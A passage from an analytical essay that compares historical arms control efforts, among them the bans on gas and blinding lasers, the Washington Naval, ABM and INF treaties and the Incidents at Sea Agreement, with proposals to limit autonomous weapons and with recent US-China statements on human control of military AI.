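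The best evidence for the taboo is how governments' excuses for using gas have changed. In 1915 Germany argued that gas was no crueller than artillery. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, then said that it supported the general ban but had a right to defend its territory. Price (2013) argued that a large gas attack in Syria that year had even strengthened the taboo, since both sides denied responsibility. In *Rules of Engagement*, from the American history programme BackStory, Price argues that people grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas.

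Fear of retaliation seems to best explain which states used gas and which did not up to 1945. Gas was also of limited use, so states gave up little by not using it, and a threat deters best when there is little to gain by ignoring it. The taboo against gas is harder to measure, but it helps explain why most states have not used lethal gas since then, even against enemies that had none.

### Gas after 1945

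Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used them on a large scale in the 1980s. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention went further than the Protocol by banning possession as well as use, and set up an international inspectorate. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and then used gas again. A government can therefore violate the taboo even when it cares enough about it to deny doing so.

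In Ukraine the dispute is mainly about tear gas, which police may use on crowds but the 1993 convention bans as a method of warfare. Ukraine says that Russian forces have used munitions with riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals more than 14,000 times since 2022, and that troops needed medical care in about 3,000 cases. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military. The investigation concerned a grenade that a drone dropped into a trench in September 2024. Laboratories approved by the inspectorate confirmed tear gas in samples from the scene, but it was Ukraine that identified the attacker. Russia denies using illegal munitions. In November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop the alleged use, according to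 Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026).

Western intelligence agencies think that Russia uses the gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and then shoots at them. This fits Devereaux's view that gas is useful when armies are stuck in place, though his essay deals only with lethal gas. It also suggests that a "no gas" rule is clearest for the deadliest agents and less clear for mild ones, which governments also use at home.

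### Expanding bullets and blinding lasers

The 1899 conference also banned bullets that expand or flatten in the body. Armies have mostly obeyed, and they gave up little because ordinary rifle bullets are deadly enough. Many police forces use expanding bullets because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit someone else. Britain had used them in its colonial wars before the ban, though Charli Carpenter, a political scientist writing at Duck of Minerva, cites this as a ban that came before the weapon was in wide use. Lena Trabucco notes in a Hoover Institution essay that many colonial powers claimed the ban applied only to wars between European countries. The United States never joined the ban and has used expanding bullets in some hostage rescues and counterterrorism operations.

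An older rule shows that wording based on a ban's purpose lasts longer than a numerical limit. In 1868 European governments banned explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grams, because bullets that exploded inside soldiers caused terrible wounds. Armies now routinely break the weight limit with tracer rounds and small grenades, but they don't commonly use bullets meant to explode in the body.

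The drafters of the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers also based their limits on a weapon's purpose. Several armed forces already had lasers that could harm eyes. British warships carried lasers to dazzle pilots in the 1982 Falklands War. The US Army was developing the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser for finding and disabling enemy optics. Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, was marketing the ZM-87, a portable laser that could injure eyes from kilometres away.

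The protocol bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. It also bans transferring them, but not making or storing them. It does not cover blindness caused incidentally by a lawful use of lasers, such as an attack on a tank's sights.

The United States cancelled its rifle laser in October 1995, the same month states adopted the protocol, and China reportedly ended production of the ZM-87 some years later. Armies gave up lasers intended to blind permanently but kept nearly all their other lasers, including rangefinders, lasers that guide bombs, and dazzlers that blind only for a moment.

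People draw opposite lessons from the blinding laser protocol. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn argues that early, narrow and technically clear bans can steer weapons development. Commenters on Carpenter's post objected that the protocol required states to give up almost nothing, and one wrote that the Pentagon had drafted the text. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but the protocol's exception for incidental blinding supports the objection.

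The cancelled American programme shows that the protocol required states to give up something real. But dazzlers, which can put a soldier out of action long enough to be militarily useful, remain legal. The case therefore supports a preventive ban on a weapon that has a lawful substitute, but we can learn little from it about whether states would give up a weapon without one.

### The closest match for autonomous weapons

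Of these cases, submarines are the closest match to autonomous weapons. Many armed forces value both and will not easily accept a complete ban, so most proposals for autonomous weapons would allow some uses and restrict others. A rule that a person must approve each attack resembles the submarine's duty to surface. Approval takes time and depends on a radio link that an enemy can detect or jam, so the rule removes the weapon's advantage when its user needs it most.

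Suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 percent of an army's drones before an operator can approve their attacks. If the army obeys the rule and aborts those missions, it needs 2.5 times as many drones (1 / 0.4) to make the same number of attacks. An army that is losing, or that suspects its enemy of cheating, will find that hard to accept.

Autonomous weapons differ from submarines in ways that make limits easier to keep in some respects and harder in others. Submarine captains had no practical way to make room for a freighter's crew, but engineers can make human control easier to maintain, for example with the fibre-optic cables that both armies use in Ukraine. Commanders can also set limits before launch, which don't require a working link. However, survivors of a torpedo attack could report whether the submarine had given warning, while survivors of a drone attack usually can't know whether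 a person approved it. False accusations would be easy to make and hard to refute, much as Britain in August 1940 could not know that the bombers over London had lost their way. There is also no obvious equivalent of the neutral United States of 1915, since the most powerful countries are developing autonomous weapons themselves.

Nunn proposes prohibiting weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control, which would be closer to the gas and laser bans. "No machine may choose to attack a person" is almost as simple as "no gas", and soldiers as well as civilians might welcome it. But an army can comply with a gas ban by leaving its gas in a depot, while a drone allowed to hunt vehicles could also hunt people, and most vehicles have people in them. The laser protocol's test of what a weapon is designed for would also be difficult to apply, because a drone needs to recognise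 people to avoid them and could use the same ability to attack them.

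## Agreements between rivals on ships, missiles and sensors

Revulsion at gas and blinding lasers helped states to ban them. Rival powers have also limited weapons for practical reasons, such as saving money or making a surprise attack less tempting. These limits extended to equipment that was not considered especially cruel, such as radars. Some of the agreements covered unmanned vehicles, automatic machinery or networked sensors, which makes them closer precedents for controlling autonomous weapons than most humanitarian bans.

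### Battleships by the ton

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning fleets that they could hardly afford. Scharre and Lamberth name the wish to avoid a costly race as a primary motive for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which France and Italy also signed. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's aircraft carriers and of its capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so each total allowed a certain number of ships of the largest size:

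| State | Capital ships (tons) | Ships of the largest size | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

The treaty allowed Japan less capital-ship tonnage than the United States, but the United States had two oceans to cover. If it kept half its capital ships in the Atlantic, it would have had 262,500 tons in the Pacific against Japan's 315,000. The treaty also froze fortifications on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines, which made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan.

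Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the navies scrapped dozens of capital ships, some of them unfinished. From 1923 until the treaty expired at the end of 1936, none of the three largest navies began a new battleship. The treaty was only partly responsible, because Congress was already reluctant to pay for the American programme.

Much of the competition moved to other ships. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so navies built many as close to those limits as they could. The United States and Japan also each converted two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Both Japanese carriers took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor, which sank or damaged eight American battleships. A limit on autonomous weapons could similarly push money into decision-support systems.

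A further treaty, agreed in London in 1930, capped cruisers too and set a separate allowance for those with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan armed its Mogami-class cruisers with 6.1-inch guns but designed the ships to take larger ones, and it fitted 8-inch guns after the treaties lapsed. The work took months in a dockyard, so a rival had a better chance of noticing it than of noticing a software change.

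Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty because it had come to see the ratio as a humiliation and an obstacle to its plans in Asia. In 1937 it began building the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the old size limit.

### The ABM Treaty and the radars of a network

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the main precedent for limiting a network. A defence against nuclear missiles needs radars to find incoming warheads, computers to predict their paths and interceptors to hit them. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences because they can make striking first more attractive. A defence with 500 interceptors would fail against 5,000 warheads, but it might stop most of the 300 that survive a surprise attack.

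The text, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, sets these limits among others:

- Each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. A later protocol cut this to one area.
- Around the capital, the defence's radars had to stand within six circular complexes, each no more than 3 km across.
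- Around the silos, each side could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones.
- New early-warning radars could stand only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward.
- Neither side could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- Neither side could develop "automatic or semi-automatic" systems for rapidly reloading launchers.

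The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. A radar placed this way can detect warheads while they are still far away, which is enough for a warning. It can't track them once they have passed overhead, so it can't guide interceptors that protect a city far inland. According to Britannica's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, the rule was meant to prevent a nationwide battle management system. Radars were also a good choice for limits because the large ones took years to build and satellites could see them under construction, while interceptors are much easier to hide.

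The ban on rapid reloading protected the limit on launchers. If an attack lasts T minutes and reloading takes r minutes, the defender can fire:

shots = launchers × (1 + T / r), with T / r rounded down

In a 20-minute attack, 100 launchers that take two hours to reload can fire 100 interceptors. If reloading takes five minutes, they can fire 500, and a rival that counts launchers from space will badly underestimate the defence.

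The word "automatic" in this rule refers to loading machinery. The treaty did not restrict the computers or require a person to approve an interception, so a defence of Moscow that fired by itself would have complied. The treaty is therefore a precedent for limiting what a network can detect and how fast it can fire, but not for keeping it under human control.

A reloading rule could slow the launch of some drone swarms. Ten trucks with 12 launch tubes each can fire 120 drones at once, but if reloading takes hours, they can fire few more in a short battle. A quadcopter can take off from any field, so the rule would affect only heavier drones.

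The negotiators also worried that either side might upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to stop nuclear warheads. Such an upgrade might not be visible from outside, so they banned both the upgrade and testing the missiles "in an ABM mode", because each side could watch the other's missile tests from a distance. A similar ban on testing drones in a fully autonomous mode would be weaker, since engineers can do much of that testing in simulation.

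### Krasnoyarsk, lasers and the American exit

In 1984 the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Britannica puts the site 800 km from the nearest border, and the radar faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the negotiators had exempted. In 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

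The rule on location allowed the United States to identify the problem before the radar was in operation, but the exception for space tracking gave the Soviet Union grounds to defend the radar for five years. Autonomous weapons would be harder to regulate, because satellites can't detect software and an exception for defensive weapons would invite similar arguments about purpose.

The other long dispute was over technology that did not exist in 1972. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* (1985) reprints an agreed statement under which limits on future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, would be "subject to discussion". The Reagan administration wanted to test space-based defences and concluded that the treaty allowed it to develop and test such systems. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* defended this reading and called the text "at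 best ambiguous".

The stricter reading fits the text better. The treaty defines a missile defence by its function, as a system to counter ballistic missiles in flight, and describes such a system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The word "currently" implies that its drafters expected other components later, and the ban on space-based systems has no exception for them. Even so, a government still looked for a way around this functional definition.

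The treaty let either side leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states, and left in June 2002. It later put interceptors for ballistic missiles on Aegis warships, which the treaty's ban on sea-based defences would have forbidden.

### When a drone counts as a missile

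The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The ban covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, since the two can look the same from outside. The same approach to autonomy would ban remotely piloted drones along with autonomous ones, which no army fighting today is likely to accept.

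The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. It banned ground-launched cruise missiles that carried weapons and had ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The definition described a familiar kind of missile in 1987, but after the United States armed its Predator and Reaper drones, Russia argued that they fitted it too. American officials replied that drones, unlike missiles, are aircraft that land and fly again.

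The wording gave Russia's argument some support because it did not mention single use. But Russia pressed the argument hardest after the United States had accused it of testing a banned missile, and it was developing large armed drones of its own. Both governments knew about unmanned aircraft in 1987 and did not try to ban them, so the American reading is closer to what they intended.

The Shahed-type one-way attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine fly on wings, carry a warhead, launch from a rack on the ground and can travel well over 500 km. The INF Treaty would almost certainly have banned them, whether a person or a program chose the target. That makes it the clearest example of a treaty between rivals that covered a class of unmanned weapons. It defined the weapons it banned by range and launch method, which outsiders can observe.

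The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. American intelligence officials said Russia had tested it beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships, and over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, they said, the tests helped Russia develop a banned missile. Russia denied this and said the missile could fly only 480 km. An army could develop an autonomous weapon in a similar way, by testing target recognition with an operator approving each attack and testing automatic flight separately.

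The other reason the United States left the treaty was China, which had never been a party to it. The head of US Pacific Command told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if it had applied to them.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not limit anyone's weapons. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes played chicken. In May 1967 the US destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The two navies then agreed on rules of behaviour:

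- Ships that watch the other side must keep a safe distance and stay out of its formations.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Captains must use agreed signals to announce manoeuvres at close quarters.
- Each side must give notice of exercises that endanger ships or aircraft.
- Officers from both sides must meet every year to review incidents.

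The US navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy signed the agreement, and it did not need the Senate's approval. Serious incidents became less common but did not stop. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

The agreement doesn't cover unmanned craft, because it defines a warship as having an officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, and includes only manned aircraft. Encounters involving unmanned craft have since become common. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater glider off the Philippines and kept it for five days. In March 2023, according to the Pentagon, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of a Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. China and Russia may have felt able to take these risks because nobody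 was aboard either craft.

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous craft, modelled on the 1972 one. Players in the 2024 wargame on avoiding collisions with Chinese unmanned vessels also favoured new safety rules. To work for machines, such rules would need more precise wording. An experienced captain knows what a safe distance is, but software needs a number. One way to choose it is to allow enough time for a supervisor to notice a problem and intervene:

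distance = closing speed × time to intervene

If two unmanned boats close at 30 metres per second and their supervisors need two minutes to respond, the boats should stay 3.6 km apart. Aircraft that close at 300 metres per second would need 36 km, which is impractical in a narrow strait. The parties could settle for less time in such straits, or require people to fly the aircraft by remote control.

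The ban on simulated attacks is easy to apply to drone boats, which can keep their launchers pointed away and their targeting radar off. Signals are harder to adapt. If a light marked a boat as unmanned, other captains would know not to expect an answer by radio, but they would also know that they could sink it without killing anyone. In RAND's wargame about thinking machines, China may have attacked unmanned craft for that reason.

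Rules of behaviour avoid the problem of inspecting software. A drone boat that comes within 3.6 km of a destroyer has broken the rule, and its owner is responsible, whether a person or a program was steering. But these rules are for peacetime and would not limit autonomous attacks once a war had begun.

### New START and the statements on human control

New START, which Asia Times describes as the last nuclear arms control agreement between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. These limits did not cover Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia was developing. The treaty let either side raise new kinds of weapon for discussion, but doing so did not by itself limit them.

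The United States and China have never had a treaty of this sort. They have made several statements about AI and crises, in very different forms:

| Date | Commitment | How it was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House statement; China's summary made the same point |
| September 2026 | Hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments |
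| September 2026 | Sign a memorandum on military crisis communication | Statements by both governments |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Spoken account by a US official |

The 2024 statement came from a meeting in Lima between Presidents Biden and Xi. The White House said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* calls it the first such agreement between the two, after China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months.

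Biden and Xi's promise not to give AI control over nuclear weapons required little of either country. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it did not arise from concern that either was about to hand over control, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Preventive agreements are often easiest to reach before either side is close to doing what they prohibit. But the statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the warning systems that inform it. A president who orders a launch because an AI has wrongly reported an attack is still in control of the decision. Petrov could reject a false alarm in 1983 because he had a second source to check, and the statement doesn't require one.

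In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up the AI dialogue and the incident channel, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude the memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Progress had been slow, since Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had already said in November 2025 that the two sides should set up military channels, according to Fox News' *Trump announces China trip for April*. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, describes China's one-page statement on the September summit as light on details.

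The broadest commitment is also the least documented. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. In China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he does not mention military decisions. Trump said at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

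AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing two different promises. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then spoke of "major military actions". The first version would rule out a Phalanx gun firing by itself, which neither navy is likely to have intended. The second would allow nearly every autonomous weapon in service or development, because a single drone attack is not a major operation. It would also not cover the accidental exchange of fire between two swarms that Altmann and Sauer fear, because nobody would have launched that exchange as an operation.

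"Involved" is also a weak word, since it could describe an officer who switches on a swarm and then stops supervising it. China has used an especially narrow definition of an autonomous weapon, which according to Breaking Defense covers only systems that have no human oversight and that nobody can shut off. Two governments could therefore make the same statement about human control and mean very different things. As of late November, neither the United States nor China had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

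Matthijs Maas, who has studied the lessons of nuclear arms control for military AI, argues that many military uses of AI will remain prone to accidents caused by complexity, which makes assurances of meaningful human control largely inadequate. States that give such assurances therefore have reason to add practical measures, such as separation distances and a working hotline.

### What two governments can settle between themselves

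Two rivals that make a deal have one relationship to manage. Counting each pair of countries, the five parties to the Washington treaty had ten, and the 128 countries that agreed on a text about autonomous weapons in September 2026 have 8,128.

An agreement between only two parties can be very specific. The Rush-Bagot Agreement of 1817, described in *The Beginning of Arms Control*, let Britain and the United States each keep one warship on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper Great Lakes, with a single 18-pound cannon per ship. A treaty open to other states could hardly set such detailed limits for one pair of neighbours. The ABM Treaty also let each side choose what to defend. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States protected a missile field in North Dakota until it shut its system down in 1976.

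Two parties can also amend an agreement quickly. Washington and Moscow reduced the ABM sites permitted to each side from two to one two years after signing. They had a standing commission to discuss ambiguous activities in private, where a government could explain itself or quietly stop. Each could also respond in kind if the other cheated, whereas a small party to an open treaty can do little but complain when a great power violates it.

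The main weakness of these agreements is that they don't bind other countries. China's missiles undermined the INF Treaty, which China had never signed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger for AI. It proposes that the United States and China lead an agreement to halt work on AI more capable than people, and notes that the agreement would be more flexible if fewer parties were needed to change it. But it also predicts that, without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

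Military contacts between rivals can also break down. The American and Soviet navies kept meeting annually through some of the worst years of the Cold War, but China suspended defence contacts with the United States in August 2022, part of what the Carnegie Endowment (2023) calls a long "on-again, off-again" pattern. Carnegie expected the links restored in 2023 to remove only a small part of the risk in the Western Pacific. A channel for AI incidents will be of little use if one side stops answering in a crisis.

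An agreement between the United States and China on autonomous weapons makes most sense for situations where their forces could start a war by accident, such as encounters between unmanned craft near Taiwan or the use of AI in nuclear warning. It could do much less about cheap attack drones, because Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Turkey already make them and would not be bound by it.

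## Comparisons across many arms control cases

A single treaty's success or failure usually has several plausible explanations. The ban on blinding lasers may have held because the injury horrified people, because the text was narrow, or because lasers that dazzle temporarily could do much the same job. Comparing many attempts at restraint can help separate such explanations by showing whether limits tend to hold where a condition is present and fail where it is absent.

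### Three lists of factors

In *Autonomous weapons*, the legal scholar Sean Watts (2016) applied a six-factor model of what makes weapons easier or harder to regulate. According to Scharre and Lamberth's summary, weapons resist regulation if they are effective, if armed forces already use them widely, or if they cause wounds that military hospitals know how to treat. Novelty can make regulation easier or harder. Powerful states often try to restrict weapons that disrupt the existing order, but they rarely succeed. Notoriety, meaning public disapproval, makes regulation easier.

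Rebecca Crootof (2015), also a legal scholar, asked a narrower question, which is what makes a complete ban succeed. A ban counts as successful if states adopt it and it limits use of the weapon. Crootof found eight traits that seem to help:

- The weapon causes unnecessary suffering.
- Its users can't aim it at lawful targets or control its effects.
- It is not very effective.
- Another weapon can do the same job.
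- The ban is clear and narrow.
- Earlier rules covered this weapon or a similar one.
- The public and campaign groups press for a ban.
- Enough states commit to it, including those that make or use the weapon.

Some of these traits matter more than others. Crootof thinks the charge of unnecessary suffering adds little, because campaigners make it against nearly every weapon. Most failed bans covered extremely effective weapons that nothing else could replace. Public pressure is "far from decisive", as decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons show. A 2017 treaty banned them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

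Watts and Crootof both concluded that a treaty against autonomous weapons was unlikely, but for nearly opposite reasons. Crootof thought states would not give up weapons that had proved uniquely effective, such as ships' close-defence guns. Watts thought states were unwilling to commit themselves because they were uncertain how effective the weapons would be. Both could be right, since navies know what a gun like the Phalanx can do but in 2016 knew much less about drones that hunt for targets. But if effectiveness counts against a treaty whether or not it has been proven, it can hardly predict anything except failure. No treaty has followed in the decade since, so both forecasts were correct. This only weakly supports their lists of factors, because arms control is rare and anyone who always predicted failure would usually be right.

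Scharre and Lamberth merged the two lists into two conditions, desirability (a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness) and feasibility (the clarity of the rule, states' ability to comply and to check compliance, and the number of states that must agree). Military value counts most. States have banned gas, but the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals even though nuclear weapons do far more harm.

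Scharre and Lamberth also found that an agreement's legal status made little or no difference to its success. The United States and the Soviet Union signed no agreement on neutron bombs, yet both refrained from deploying them, while governments broke binding treaties on gas and bombing.

### Coding success

Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful if it restrains what states develop, produce, deploy or use, even if a few of them violate it. Their summary table has 44 entries, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Grouping their labels gives these totals:

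| Outcome | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, sometimes with exceptions | 24 | Blinding lasers, biological weapons |
| Partly successful | 5 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Short-lived, or collapsed later | 6 | Battleship limits, missile defences |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, rules for submarines |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows |

The table also allows a rough check of their conclusion that complete bans last better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. Of the 16 complete bans on using a weapon that came into force and have a known outcome, 11 count as successes. The table also has four rules that allowed some uses, covering submarines, incendiary weapons, landmines before 1997, and the bombing of undefended cities. None is a clear success.

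If the type of rule made no difference, the probability that all four would fall among the nine cases without a clear success would be:

C(9,4) / C(20,4) = 126 / 4,845 ≈ 2.6%

The strength of this evidence depends on a few judgements. The table rates the limits on incendiary weapons as a mixed success. If they counted as a full success, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed would rise to about 15 percent. The table also labels the bombing rule a ban on use, though it protected only undefended cities, so the sorting into bans and partial rules is open to dispute too.

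The calculation also wrongly treats the cases as independent. Seven of the 44 entries concern poison or gas, and Scharre and Lamberth themselves argue that the modern bans on chemical weapons built on much older prohibitions of poison, so these entries are closer to one connected case than to seven separate ones.

Researchers can also classify the same case differently. Scharre and Lamberth call the 1899 ban on expanding bullets a success on the battlefield, while Trabucco cites it to show how fragile humanitarian law is when enforcement is weak. The classification depends on whether they are judging armies' behaviour or the strength of the law.

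Assessments of arms control also depend on when they were made. In 2022 the landmine ban was judged "generally successful" and the limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals were still in force. Since then, five European states have left the ban, and New START, which set the nuclear limits, has expired.

### Counting agreements and members

A larger dataset reduces the dependence on famous cases. Wan and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University in Sweden to sort 128 arms control agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, by the oversight they provide:

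1. Verified compliance: an independent body has the right to check.
2. Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves and nobody checks.
3. Consultation: parties can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
4. No oversight at all.

The largest group of agreements, about 50 or nearly 40 percent, had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues infer that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that this opportunity ended as relations with Russia worsened.

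The analysis came from a two-day research sprint in April 2026 by about 60 professionals, young researchers and students. The sprint took place online and involved more than 20 teams, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. Results produced that quickly are best treated as provisional, and one classification looks doubtful. Wan and colleagues list the SALT agreements of the 1970s as an example of independent inspection, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that SALT relied on each side's own satellites and other means.

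The number of new agreements may also have fallen after the 1990s because states had already covered the weapons that are easiest to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, still applies, so states did not need to write another one in the 2000s. Inspections under existing agreements can continue even as new agreements become rarer. The expiry of New START is better evidence that arms control has declined, because it ended an arrangement that had been working.

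The 40 percent figure also does not show that agreements without oversight fail. The 1925 ban on using gas largely held in the Second World War without inspectors, while the INF Treaty collapsed despite having them. To find out how much oversight helps, researchers would have to record whether states complied with each of the 128 agreements, as well as what the texts provide.

*Arms Control and Lethal Autonomy*, by the American research organisation CNA, examined which countries had signed six agreements that restrict weapons such as blinding lasers, incendiary bombs, chemical weapons and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China had all signed five and declined the sixth, the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Iran and Syria had each signed one, and North Korea had signed none. CNA concludes that the three major powers tend to make the same choice about whether to join, and that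 American forces should expect to face autonomous weapons in battle even if a treaty restricts them.

The choice of agreements affects that pattern. CNA's list includes a landmine agreement that all three powers signed, which must be the CCW protocol, since none of them joined the Mine Ban Treaty. If that treaty were added, all three would have refused two of the seven agreements, both of them complete bans that other states had negotiated outside the CCW. The three governments seem to accept limits that leave them the weapons they want. An agreement that suits one of them may therefore suit the others, but persuading one to give up weapons it wants would not necessarily persuade the others to do the same.

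### Few cases, and mostly easy ones

Crootof's appendix reviews nine kinds of weapon. Eight traits, each present or absent, can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so nine cases leave at least 247 combinations without an example. If most of the successful bans were narrow, covered weapons of little use and had popular support, comparing the cases will not show which of these traits mattered.

These comparisons also rely on the cases that people remember. They omit the many weapons that states never tried to limit, and failed talks leave fewer records than treaties do. Scharre and Lamberth count 17 different years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss arms control, and some of those meetings produced no agreement. A database of agreements leaves out such failures, as well as tacit restraint such as the decisions on neutron bombs.

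A more serious problem is that states mostly try to ban weapons they can do without. Suppose they try to ban 40 weapons they hardly want and ten they value, and 36 of the first group of bans hold but only two of the second. The overall success rate is 76 percent, but the rate for weapons that states value is only 20 percent. Several entries in Scharre and Lamberth's table probably belong to the first group, including the bans on weapons on the Moon, in Antarctica and on the seabed. The sawback bayonet of the First World War is another. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried one, and an ordinary bayonet served just as well.

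Judgements of a weapon's military value can be circular, because researchers make them after learning whether a ban worked. Crootof notes that many writers attribute the success of the chemical weapons ban to the low value of gas to powerful states, but also that gas has proved useful in many situations. Budgets, stockpiles and training manuals from before a ban are safer evidence, because they show how much armed forces valued a weapon when they still had a choice. The Pentagon's budget requests for autonomy show that it values autonomous weapons, which places them among the weapons that are hard to restrict.

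### Public opinion and the landmine model

Campaigners can do little to change a weapon's military value, but they can try to stigmatize the weapon. Opinion surveys are one way to measure their progress.

The most cited survey is a 2013 poll of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. Among those who had an opinion, 68 percent opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons. Carpenter asked about "the trend toward using completely autonomous" weapons in war, calling them either robotic weapons or lethal robots. She described them as weapons that choose targets and fire by themselves, "without a human in the loop". Crootof objects that people may have pictured machines with no restrictions, and that nobody knows how many would oppose a weapon with preset limits. A gun that shoots only at incoming missiles also fits the description, but few respondents probably had one in mind.

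Leaving out people without an opinion also raises the figure. If one person in five was undecided, 68 percent of the rest would be about 54 percent of everyone. However, a later European poll also found majority support for a ban, at 73 percent. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, announced that result in November 2019. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Communications of the ACM, treats an open letter signed by more than 3,100 AI and robotics researchers as a sign of broad consensus, but the signatories were self-selected.

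Both polls predate the current wars, and people under attack may be more willing to accept a weapon that protects them. Even lopsided public opinion has limited influence. During the Washington conference of 1921–22, the American delegation received about 400,000 letters and telegrams asking for limits on submarines and about 4,000 in favour of unrestricted use. Governments eventually agreed on rules, but these collapsed in wartime.

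The campaign against landmines turned disapproval into a treaty, so opponents of autonomous weapons have copied much of its strategy. That strategy transfers badly, for several reasons:

- Mines cause a typical injury, but a wound from a drone looks the same whoever chose the target.
- Photographs of maimed civilians and figures from field hospitals made the harm from mines vivid. Campaigners have no comparable evidence for autonomous weapons.
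- The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but sounds like science fiction, which has let governments call the discussion premature. This matters less now that armies are buying the software.
- The main legal charge against mines was that they can't tell a soldier from a child. The same charge against autonomous weapons could weaken as recognition software improves.
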